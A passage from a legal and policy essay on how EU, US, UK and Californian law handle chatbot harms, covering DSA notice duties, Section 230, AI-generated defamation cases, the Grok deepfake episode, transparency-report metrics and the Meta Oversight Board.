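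OpenAI's first risk assessment may show which reading of the law the company has adopted. If the assessment leaves out ordinary chat, the Commission will have to decide whether to object, and the EU courts may ultimately settle the question.

### Do notice duties follow?

Article 16 of the DSA, which requires notice and action, applies to hosting services, so it covers a search engine only if the search engine also counts as a host. The DSA leaves open whether search engines do. Recital 28 lists them among the services that can be protected from liability "to the extent that" they qualify as conduits, caches or hosts. During negotiations, the Council proposed a separate category for search engines, with the liability protection of caching services, but the final text has no such category.

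Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that search engines must be hosts because they store people's queries to personalise results. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) makes a similar argument about the feedback that chatbots store, but legal scholars have not reached a consensus. The argument makes ChatGPT a host only of what users type and upload. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers do not meet the definition, so the argument is of limited use to someone with a complaint about an answer.

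If ChatGPT is a host because it stores conversations, someone in the head teacher's position could also argue that it has to accept notices about everything in them, including the replies. Article 16 refers to illegal items present on a host's service and does not specify who wrote them. The difficulty is that Article 16 treats a valid notice as giving the host knowledge of the illegal item, and a host that knows and does nothing can lose its protection from liability. The provider has no such protection for text that its own model wrote.

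OpenAI already offers a form for reporting illegal content, which it describes as "pursuant to Article 16". The head teacher can therefore send a notice about a generated answer, whether or not the law obliges OpenAI to accept it.

Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files, are a clearer case. Users supply the material, ask OpenAI to store it, and can make the result public and searchable. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this makes ChatGPT an online platform as well as a search engine. The DSA makes an exception for minor features that cannot work without the main service, such as the comments section of an online newspaper, and OpenAI might argue that custom GPTs fall under it. The Commission did not designate ChatGPT as a platform, and the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown. Even if custom GPTs led to such a designation,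 private conversations would still not count as public content.

### Chatbots outside the top tier

Many chatbots have none of the top-tier duties. An assistant that searches the web but has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish its user numbers and meet the general duties of an intermediary. It does not have to assess systemic risks or pay for an audit. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* still advises companies with growing search features to start preparing for those duties.

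Unless the Commission or a court accepts Lorente and Gardhouse's broader theory, an assistant that never searches the web cannot enter the top tier as a search engine, however many users it has. It could enter only as a platform, and only if it made users' material public.

Companion chatbots are in this position unless they add web search. Character.AI's public character pages look like an online platform, so the DSA's rules on notices, complaints and minors could apply to that part of the service. But a companion app whose only character is written by the company might have no public user content. It may be a host because it stores users' messages, or it may not be an intermediary service, in which case the DSA does not apply. EU consumer and data protection law would apply either way.

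The 45 million threshold measures how many people a service reaches, not how much each of them relies on it. An app with two million users who talk to it for hours every day is below the threshold, while a search engine that people use for a few seconds at a time can be far above it. Counting users made sense for risks that grow with the size of an audience, such as the spread of illegal posts, but dependence can be severe even in a small group.

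The Commission can more easily regulate a chatbot that is built into a service it has already designated. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into Grok as part of its supervision of X, and it did not have to decide what kind of service Grok would be on its own. The same model could therefore face very different scrutiny inside a large social network than in a separate app.

### Section 230 and generated text

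The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA's duties. Its central rule for online services is Section 230, a 1996 provision that prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection does not apply when the service is itself "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

A chatbot's answer appears to fail that test. During the Supreme Court's hearing in Gonzalez v. Google in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text composed by AI goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and so would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have taken the same view. But Gorsuch's remark was not a ruling, and the statute's wording leaves room to argue that it protects answers that closely follow a source.

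Two appeals court decisions help show when Section 230 might protect a chatbot's output. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), Google's automated search preview ran together text from two legal cases, making a man appear to be linked to a child abuse offence. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from someone else and Google had only excerpted them. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and that Section 230 did not protect them, even though users had made the videos. A chatbot that quotes a defamatory web page resembles the Google preview, but one that invents an accusation goes further than TikTok did, because nobody else wrote the words.

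Two rulings on chatbots from May 2025 did not decide whether Section 230 covers them. In Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement, which is close to case A. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under defamation law, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company behind a chatbot app. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective. The company had sought dismissal on free speech grounds, not under Section 230.

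Design claims matter in cases of dependence because they need not rest on any particular message. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because the claim concerned Snap's own product and not what users published. The man in case B could frame a complaint the same way, though he would still have to prove that the design was defective and had harmed him.

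US and EU law both distinguish what users supply from what the company produces, but the consequences differ. In the US, a provider that falls outside Section 230 loses a defence and faces ordinary lawsuits. In the EU, a provider whose text falls outside the hosting rules also loses a defence, but it may escape a host's duties to accept notices and explain decisions.

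## Notice and takedown

Under notice and takedown, a company that stores other people's material is not liable for it, provided that it removes illegal items once it knows about them. This is reasonable when the company did not write the material and cannot check all of it in advance. The rule's main assumption is that someone else wrote the material, which is false for a chatbot's replies because the provider's own model writes them.

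### From copyright law to Article 16

The procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998. Under Section 512 of the act, a copyright owner sends a hosting company a signed notice that identifies the original work, the unauthorised copy and where to find it. A company that promptly removes the copy generally owes no damages for storing it. The user who posted it can object, and the company then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued.

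Copyright suits this procedure fairly well. A reviewer can compare the copy with the original, and deleting the copy removes what harmed the owner. Even with copyright, companies are biased towards removal, because they risk money by leaving an item up and very little by taking it down.

Defamation is harder, since nobody can tell from a post alone whether an accusation is true. The US never extended the procedure to it. Under Section 230, a platform that ignores a complaint about a user's defamatory post keeps its protection. The EU chose differently. In 2000 it made a host's protection depend on what the host knew about any kind of illegal content, though it laid down no procedure for telling the host. Article 16 of the DSA supplied one, and Article 17 added a duty to give reasons:

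1. Someone sends a notice through an electronic form that the host must provide. The notice explains why the material is illegal, gives its location and the sender's contact details, and states that the sender believes the complaint to be accurate.
2. The host confirms receipt without undue delay.
3. The host reviews the notice diligently and objectively, by hand or by machine.
4. The host tells the sender what it has decided, how to contest the decision, and whether it used automation.
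5. If the host restricts the material, it gives its reasons to the user who supplied it.
6. If the host leaves the material up, it may lose its protection from liability. A notice has this effect only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

### When the recipient complains

Private messages have no bystanders either, but reporting still works to some extent because the recipient can report the sender. People who receive threats or fraudulent offers usually did not ask for them and have good reason to complain. WhatsApp cannot read encrypted messages in transit, but when a user reports a contact, the company receives the last few messages and can then ban the sender.

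A chatbot user can report a reply in much the same way, but she asked for the reply and may be pleased with it. There is also no sender to ban. OpenAI's DSA transparency report for 2024 lists measures the company may take after receiving a report. They all apply to users' accounts, material users have shared or search results, and none changes how the model answers. OpenAI may also use reports to improve its models, but the DSA would not require it to list that as moderation.

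The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that campaigns against harmful online content, tested OpenAI's reporting form for *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Researchers set up a ChatGPT account in Ireland for a simulated 13-year-old girl. On 17 September 2025, they submitted separate reports on 20 replies about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI answered once, after seven days, without identifying which report it was answering or offering a way to take the matter further.

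If Article 16 applied, OpenAI should have confirmed all 20 reports and later explained its decisions. But Article 16 covers illegal content, whereas CCDH selected the replies using its own definition of harm, and a reply can be dangerous for a child without being illegal. The 20 reports also came from one account on one day, so a single fault, such as a filter grouping them together, could explain all the missing answers. OpenAI may also have reviewed some reports without answering them. The test is good evidence that a child could repeatedly report alarming replies and get almost no response, but it cannot show how often OpenAI ignores reports in general.

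### Case A: a complainant with no single copy to remove

The head teacher in case A has an obvious reason to complain, and she can use the same form. Her first difficulty is saying where the accusation appears. A friend's screenshot may prove that the chatbot once accused her of theft, but the answer has no public web address. Article 16 allows other identifying information where necessary, so she could give the question, the date and the name of the model. But a reviewer who asks the same question might get a harmless answer.

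Suppose one answer in 200 about her contains the accusation. A reviewer who asks 20 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If 10,000 people ask about her, about 50 of them would read that she is a thief. The provider could search its stored transcripts for her name, which she can't do, but Article 16 does not require such a search.

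Even if the provider accepts the complaint, it can delete only part of someone else's private transcript. The deletion takes a record away from its owner and does not change the model's later answers. Because no user supplied the accusation, nobody can receive the statement of reasons or appeal the decision.

A German case about Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above ordinary search results, followed a similar course. According to the Munich regional court's judgment, LG München I (2026), a publishing house complained that overviews on 20 and 26 January linked it to subscription scams. Its lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. The publisher said that a search on 10 February still produced a summary similar in its main points. Google asked for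 more information on 24 February. Later summaries had changed, and some included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business.

Google argued that it was liable only after notice of an obvious violation. It said the complaint had not established one, because Google could not know whether the publisher had ties to the other companies. On 28 May the court rejected this defence. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, which the DSA's protection for hosts does not cover. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court also found Google could have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and failed to do so even after the complaint.

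Under this reasoning, a provider can be liable without receiving any notice, so the bargain behind notice and takedown disappears. The remedy also changes, because the court prohibited Google from repeating a list of specific claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Banning a claim suits case A better than deleting an answer, because the ban also applies to later answers. The ban has limits, since the order refers to the summaries reproduced in the judgment. German courts usually extend such orders to statements with the same substance, but a new accusation would probably require another order.

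The ruling is also provisional. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes it as an interim injunction. According to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google told the website that it planned to appeal.

### When the false statement keeps changing

An American lawsuit shows how hard it is to ban claims one by one. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was making false statements about him. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

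Starbuck's complaint then lists 22 answers that Google's AI products gave between 14 August and 17 October, according to the Delaware Superior Court in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Four placed him at the January 2021 US Capitol riot. Others accused him of sexual offences, or said that he had a criminal record or had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says all of this is invented, and Google does not contend that any of it is true.

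The court accepted these allegations only to decide whether the case could continue. It had not seen the two letters and did not know which statements they identified, so it is unclear whether Google failed to stop claims it knew about or whether its models kept producing new ones. Google said the issues mostly concerned Bard errors it had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. If Starbuck's account is right, what Google did in 2023 did not stop its later products from making false claims about him.

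On 24 July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. It did not decide whether an AI answer can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes the judge as calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law". Starbuck's earlier suit over false statements from Meta's chatbot ended in a settlement.

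Complaints matter in American defamation law even though they trigger no takedown duty. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and earlier complaints can be evidence of that. A plaintiff must also show that someone else received the statement. Google argued that Starbuck had not identified the recipients. He described two encounters with people who had seen or heard of the answers. He also cited output from Google's AI, according to which it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him. Such output is weak evidence because a model normally has no access to its usage records. Google's logs would be much better evidence, but Starbuck does not have them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the recipient was known but had not believed the answer.

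### Correcting the model

Data protection law offers the head teacher another route. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. The Munich publisher could not use this law because it protects people, not companies. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date.

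In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had murdered two of his sons. By then ChatGPT searched the web when asked about him and no longer repeated the claim, but noyb argued that the false information could remain inside the model. That month the Irish regulator was still handling the first complaint, which it had taken over.

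The disagreement between noyb and OpenAI is partly technical. A language model has no single entry for a date of birth that someone can change, as a database does. Its answer depends on billions of numerical parameters that also affect its answers about everyone else, so providers usually work around a false statement rather than correct it in the model.

An output filter compares each reply with a description of the false claim and blocks replies that match. In case A, a narrow filter might catch "stole school funds" but miss "left after money disappeared". A broader filter would catch both, but it would also block an accurate report that the head teacher had won a defamation case.

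Blocking a name is cruder, because it also prevents true statements about the person and affects everyone with the same name. It may still fail to protect the head teacher, because a reply can identify her as the head of a particular school without naming her. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 over a false statement that he had gone to prison for bribery.

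Retraining can make every wording of the false claim rarer. But the provider can't easily show that the claim is gone, for the same reason that the reviewer could not find it in 20 attempts, and the next version of the model may produce it again. Web search gives the model something to check its answer against, and it apparently helped the Norwegian man. But the Munich overviews drew on a web page and still attributed other companies' conduct to the publisher.

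### Cases B and C: nobody to send the notice

In case B, only the man could report a reply, and he finds the replies useful. If he wanted to complain, he could truthfully describe his failed attempts to cut down, but he would have no illegal reply to identify.

In a more serious case, someone with access to the account might complain, such as a parent who finds replies that encourage self-harm. Notice and takedown could then deal with those replies, but it would still judge each one separately and miss a harmful pattern in messages that are acceptable on their own.

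In case C, a few users may notice that the updated model favours one view and report it. The reviewer would find accurate answers that break no law. A sudden rise in such reports could still be a useful warning to the provider, but it would be a poor measure of persuasion because people who disagree with the slant are the most likely to notice and report it. Users the model has persuaded are likely to think its answers fair.

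### Where chatbot output becomes removable

Notice and takedown works better for material that has left the private conversation. The measures in OpenAI's transparency report mostly concern such material. The company's automated screening does too, covering shared conversations and custom GPTs.

| Material | Who can find it | What the provider can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation | Anyone with the link | Disable the link | The original conversation and any copies |
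| Public custom GPT | Anyone browsing the GPT Store | Restrict it to its creator | The creator's private use |
| Web page in a ChatGPT search | Anyone who gets that result | Block the result | The page itself |
| Generated image on a social network | Other users, including the person shown | Remove the post and its copies | The tool that made it |
| Private reply | The user | Delete part of a transcript | The model that wrote it |

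British law draws roughly the same line. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act treats AI-generated material that users share with one another as user content. A chatbot falls outside the act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

In the US, the Take It Down Act applies a form of the 1998 procedure to intimate images. Covered platforms must let people report such images, including deepfakes, and remove them and any copies within 48 hours, according to Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). A victim whose request fails can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

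Copies of known illegal images are easier to block than new images, because providers can compute a digital fingerprint of each known image and block uploads that match it. OpenAI does this for child sexual abuse material. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so OpenAI also uses classifiers to look for unknown material, and a human moderator checks what the classifiers flag.

### The Grok images

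Complainants in the Grok case had nearly everything that notice and takedown needs. From late December 2025, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, and the resulting images appeared on X. LexisNexis reports that CCDH estimated Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Posts on X have web addresses, the people shown could recognise themselves, and many of the images were plainly illegal.

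The procedure still could not keep up with the number of images. Three million images in ten days would be about 200 a minute. A woman who reported one picture could soon find another, made by anyone who had the same photograph. The obvious remedy was to restrict the tool. According to the British regulator, Ofcom (2026), X had said by 15 January 2026 that it had done so.

The restrictions were incomplete. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

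Responsibility for the images is in dispute. xAI blames users who broke its terms and evaded its safeguards. In July, it sued a user for the first time, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) adds that xAI's own reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material almost always lacked key information, which made more than 90% of them useless. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that the deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

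The British investigation, open since 12 January, has reached no decision. In October the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Those duties include taking illegal material down swiftly once X is aware of it, and also preventing people from encountering the worst of it. A breach could cost X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

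The EU's case, opened on 26 January, was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before doing so. The case does not depend on how X handled individual notices.

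## Transparency reports

CCDH's test of 20 reports from one account could not show how often OpenAI leaves reports unanswered in general. A company's transparency report has broader coverage because it includes all the notices the company received. But EU rules let the company exclude notices it decided not to act on when it calculates its median response time. The report also omits any harm that never led the company to act.

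### What companies count

The DSA has required yearly reports since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. At first each company chose its own layout. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates from July 2025. Very large services must report every six months. The main figures are:

- Orders: how often national authorities told the company to act against illegal content or hand over information, and how quickly it complied.
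- Notices: how many reports of illegal content arrived, how many came from "trusted flaggers" (expert organisations whose notices get priority), and whether the company acted because of the law or its own terms.
- Own-initiative measures: what the company restricted without an order or a notice, for example by removing or demoting a post or closing an account.
- Complaints: how many people contested a decision, and how often the company reversed it.
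- Error rates: how well the company's automated systems performed.

The template has three error measures. Accuracy is the share of all items that a system classified correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged.

Companies sort their figures into 14 subjects, from animal welfare to violence, plus a category for other breaches of their terms. The head teacher in case A could file her notice under defamation. The categories also cover election disinformation and content that promotes suicide or eating disorders. No category covers dependence, and adding one would achieve little, because the figures in each category are counts of notices about content or restrictions on it.

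The EU also keeps a public database with a separate entry for each moderation decision. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, each entry must include the date the content was posted and whether it was illegal or broke the company's terms. Each entry must also name at least one restriction on the content, payments, the service or an account, and retraining a model is not one of these. The duty to submit entries applies to online platforms, so designating ChatGPT a search engine does not by itself require OpenAI to submit its decisions.

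### How comparable the first reports were

The first reports that very large services made using the templates covered the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) says people can now "easily compare" the volume of moderation decisions across platforms.

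Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, tested this on eight large social networks. They compared the companies' reports with the 630 million entries those companies had sent to the EU's database for the same six months. The figures below cover measures the companies took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms, and the two columns should roughly match.

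| Platform | Company's report | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

Meta's figures in the two sources agree fairly well, but YouTube's differ by a factor of more than 100. Snapchat's figures for actions that followed users' notices differ in the opposite direction, with 1.76 million entries in the database and 2,961 actions in its report. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which source was more accurate, or whether the companies had made mistakes or counted different things.

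Part of the explanation may be that companies classify the same event differently. Maynard found in *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* that TikTok labelled nearly all its database entries as its own initiative, while Snapchat attributed 72% of its entries to notices of illegal content. If a user reports a post that breaks the house rules, one company may record a notice and another its own initiative. Maynard also counts 11.3 million own-initiative measures for Snapchat, not 19.8 million. Snap had replaced its first report with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April, which may account for the difference.

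The error rates need to be read with similar care. Trujillo and colleagues list Facebook's accuracy as 100% after rounding, but its recall as 52%. Both can be true because most posts are harmless, so a system that passes them is right about nearly every post even if it misses many violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. The gap is so wide that the two figures probably measure different things.

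Even reported user numbers can be doubtful. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Such errors would seriously distort estimates of the share of users a harm affects, though they matter little for a list of removals.

Similar mismatches existed before the templates. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing the reports with the database, and the database with the platforms' internal data. The templates have made the first comparison much easier, and Trujillo and colleagues used it to find these discrepancies. But the reports and the database entries come from the same company, so they can agree and both be wrong. Only the second comparison can show whether the company left something out.

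### OpenAI's reports for 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's first DSA report covered 17 February to the end of December 2024. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI mainly reported accounts it had closed because of what users typed or uploaded. It chose to classify all the measures it took on its own initiative as enforcement of its terms of use, and none as action against illegal content, even though they included closing accounts over child sexual abuse material.

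OpenAI reported that a new version of its moderation model scored 42% better than the old one in an internal test. Readers can't tell from a relative improvement how many harmful items the model misses or how many harmless ones it flags.

OpenAI's report for 2025 uses the common templates. It consists of spreadsheets and the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which explains how to read them. The report covers five services: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Listing the chat interface separately from search weakens any argument that ordinary conversations are outside the DSA altogether, though it does not mean OpenAI accepts that the top-tier duties apply to chat.

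Some of OpenAI's counting rules could easily mislead a reader:

- A warning to a user appears in the figures as a suspension of the service. A thousand "suspensions" could therefore be a thousand messages telling people to stop.
- One violation can produce several actions. If OpenAI removes an item and closes the account behind it, the total rises by two.
- Notices appear under the category that the sender chose, even if OpenAI later decided that the content broke a different rule or no rule at all.
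- The median response time for a category is the median of its subcategories' medians, whatever their size. If 1,000 notices in one subcategory had a median of two hours and three notices in another had a median of 100 hours, OpenAI would report 51 hours, although the typical notice took about two.

OpenAI reported no orders from EU authorities in either year. Authorities must know about illegal material before they can issue an order, and they do not see private conversations. OpenAI defines orders as those issued under Articles 9 and 10 of the DSA, but the European Commission asks for all orders from national authorities, "including but not limited to" those. An order under some other national law could be missing from OpenAI's reports, though there is no evidence of one.

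The measures in the cover letter, like those in the 2024 report, do not change the model's answers. The totals rise by one when OpenAI warns a user about an uploaded picture, but they would not change if it retrained ChatGPT to stop encouraging a dangerous diet.

Under the top-tier duties, OpenAI will have to publish the reports more often from January 2027. It will also have to give user numbers for each EU country. The duty to report the number of moderators, as worded, applies only to very large platforms, so OpenAI may not have to report that number for ChatGPT. None of these additions covers how conversations affect users.

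### Fifteen thousand people and a row of zeros

Suppose a companion chatbot has 10 million users, and 0.15% of them, or 15,000 people, are dependent on it. As in case B, no reply breaks a law or a rule. For simplicity, assume nothing else on the service does either.

The provider then correctly enters zero for each item in the template, because no authority has ordered it to act, no user has sent a notice, and it has restricted nothing that anyone could complain about.

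The template comes closer to measuring harm in a text field where the company must give a measure of people's exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, such as its share of all views. This is valuable on a social network because it covers what people saw as well as what moderators removed. But the 15,000 users saw no such content, so the answer here is zero too.

The error rates would not reveal the problem either. A system that looks for rule-breaking replies would correctly find none. A classifier built to identify dependent users would be 99.85% accurate even if it never flagged anyone. Its recall would be zero, so a report on a rare harm needs to include recall as well as accuracy.

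If the number of dependent users doubled to 30,000 in the next half-year, the provider would submit the same zeros, and nothing in the report would prompt a regulator to ask questions.

### Why counts can fall as harm rises

Some providers do have rules about dependence-related behaviour, and their counts of enforcement actions will not be zero. Those counts can still move in the opposite direction from the amount of rule-breaking, because they also depend on how much of it the provider catches.

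Suppose a provider forbids its chatbot to discourage people from seeing their friends. In the first half of the year, the chatbot does so 100,000 times, and the provider catches 60,000 of these replies (60%). In the second half, conversations get longer and the number of such replies rises to 150,000, but the provider has switched to a cheaper classifier that catches only 45,000 of them (30%). Harmful replies have increased by half, while actions against them have fallen by a quarter.

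Narrowing the rule would have the same effect without changing the classifier. Companies must describe substantive changes that would have altered their earlier figures, and a new classifier should count as one. A careful reader would then know not to compare the two half-years, but would not know that the harm had grown.

Notices can also fall because users who become attached to a chatbot may be less inclined to report it, especially if they fear that the company will change its personality. Notices may fall too if users move from public custom chatbots to private conversations, which strangers cannot report.

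A count can also fall because the model improved. If the provider had retrained its model so that it produced only 10,000 of these replies, and had caught 60% of them, it would have reported 6,000 actions. A reader who sees a drop cannot tell whether the model produced fewer of these replies or the provider caught a smaller share of them.

Rising counts are just as ambiguous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports by the company to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. An increase in that figure could come from more abuse, more users or better detection, so the total is a weak measure of how common the abuse is. The reports are still worth making, because each may help the police identify a child or an offender.

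These problems come from using a record of the provider's actions to measure harm. The prevalence of harm does not depend on how often the provider acted, but to measure it the provider must examine a representative sample of conversations, including ones that nobody reported.

### California's report on crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, comes closer to addressing the harm. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it could cover a general assistant like ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions.

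An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

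The reporting duty starts on 1 July 2027. Each year, operators must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention:

1. The number of times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year.
2. Their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts.
3. Their protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The office will publish data from these reports on its website. The law, unlike the DSA's templates, requires operators to count something about private conversations even when no user has broken a rule. The first reports should cover 2026.

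The number of referrals is still a count of actions. An operator that refers everyone who sounds sad will report far more referrals than one that waits for an explicit statement, even if their users are in the same state. The total also doesn't show how many people were referred. Forty referrals could mean that 40 people each had one bad evening, or that one person returned in crisis 40 times. The second pattern might indicate dependence as well as danger.

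The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which could produce a real estimate of prevalence, but it limits the report to the three listed items. An operator that knows what share of its users express suicidal thoughts could not report it, except perhaps when describing its protocols. The same limit excludes the number of minors who received the three-hour reminder, a crude measure of very long sessions that operators could easily collect.

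Enforcement of SB 243 depends on private lawsuits. Anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator broke the law can seek a court order, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This suits a user who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and received no referral, but it is a poor way to enforce the reporting duty, because few people could show that a missing or misleading report injured them. The law sets no fine for failing to report, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

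The law would probably change little for the man in case B. He is an adult and never mentions suicide, so he would not appear in the count.

### What a useful report would contain

A report that could reveal persuasion harms and dependence would need different quantities, most of them rates or comparisons.

| Quantity | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Users, conversations and hours of use, by age group | A base for turning counts into rates |
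| Share of users with signs of dependence, with the definition and range of error | The 15,000 people whom the action counts leave out |
| Share of users whose signs increased over several months | A way to tell growing reliance from steady heavy use |
| Differences in dependence and opinion between users randomly assigned to different model versions | Evidence that an update caused a change, as in case C |
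| Complaints about false answers, and how often the claim returned after a fix | A test of whether the correction worked in case A |
| Dates of changes to models, rules and classifiers | A way to separate a change in harm from a change in measurement |

Prevalence alone would not show whether the chatbot caused the dependence. Suppose the provider in the earlier example had randomly given half of its 10 million users a new version of the model, and after six months 0.18% of that group were dependent, compared with 0.12% of the other half. The overall figure would still be 0.15%, but the groups would have 9,000 and 6,000 dependent users, so the new version would have caused about 3,000 additional cases. A regulator could act on that difference without reading anyone's conversations or finding a message that broke a rule.

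Some of these figures would have to come from surveys, but providers can estimate others by running classifiers on samples of conversations. They could publish totals without names or quotations, though they would have to withhold figures for groups so small that someone might recognise a person.

A provider has a reason not to publish such figures voluntarily. If it surveys its users carefully and reports 15,000 dependent people, it will look worse than a competitor that never asked. It could also define dependence so strictly that hardly anyone qualifies. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring every large provider to use the same definition and survey questions, and to report how many people did not answer. The Commission has already prescribed in detail how to count removed posts, but its power to set templates covers reports on content moderation, so it might need another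 legal basis to require figures on dependence.

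## Appeals and oversight boards

In an appeal, someone asks the company or an outside body to reconsider a decision. Transparency reports count how many decisions users contested and how many the company reversed. Appeals suit social media because platforms remove posts and close accounts in huge numbers, and the people affected usually notice. Chatbot providers make some decisions of this kind too. But an answer that slants a user's views, or makes him rely on the chatbot a little more, is not a decision against anyone, and he has no obvious reason to contest it.

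### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over privacy and hate speech and years of complaints about unexplained removals. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board chose its first cases in October 2020 and is still the only body of its kind.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta pays into a trust and cannot take the money back. A company set up by the trust pays the Board's members and staff. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years, and can lose their seats only for breaking a code of conduct. Meta still has some influence, because it appoints the trustees and decides on future funding after reading the trust's reports on the Board's effectiveness. In May 2026 Meta extended the funding through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits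 extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The Board did not disclose the amount, but Meta had earlier promised at least $30 million a year.

A standard case goes through five stages:

1. Someone who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post first appeals to Meta, and can then go to the Board. This applies to people who reported a post as well as to its author. Meta can also refer cases itself.
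2. A committee of Board members has up to 90 days to choose cases, using criteria such as their importance and their value as precedents.
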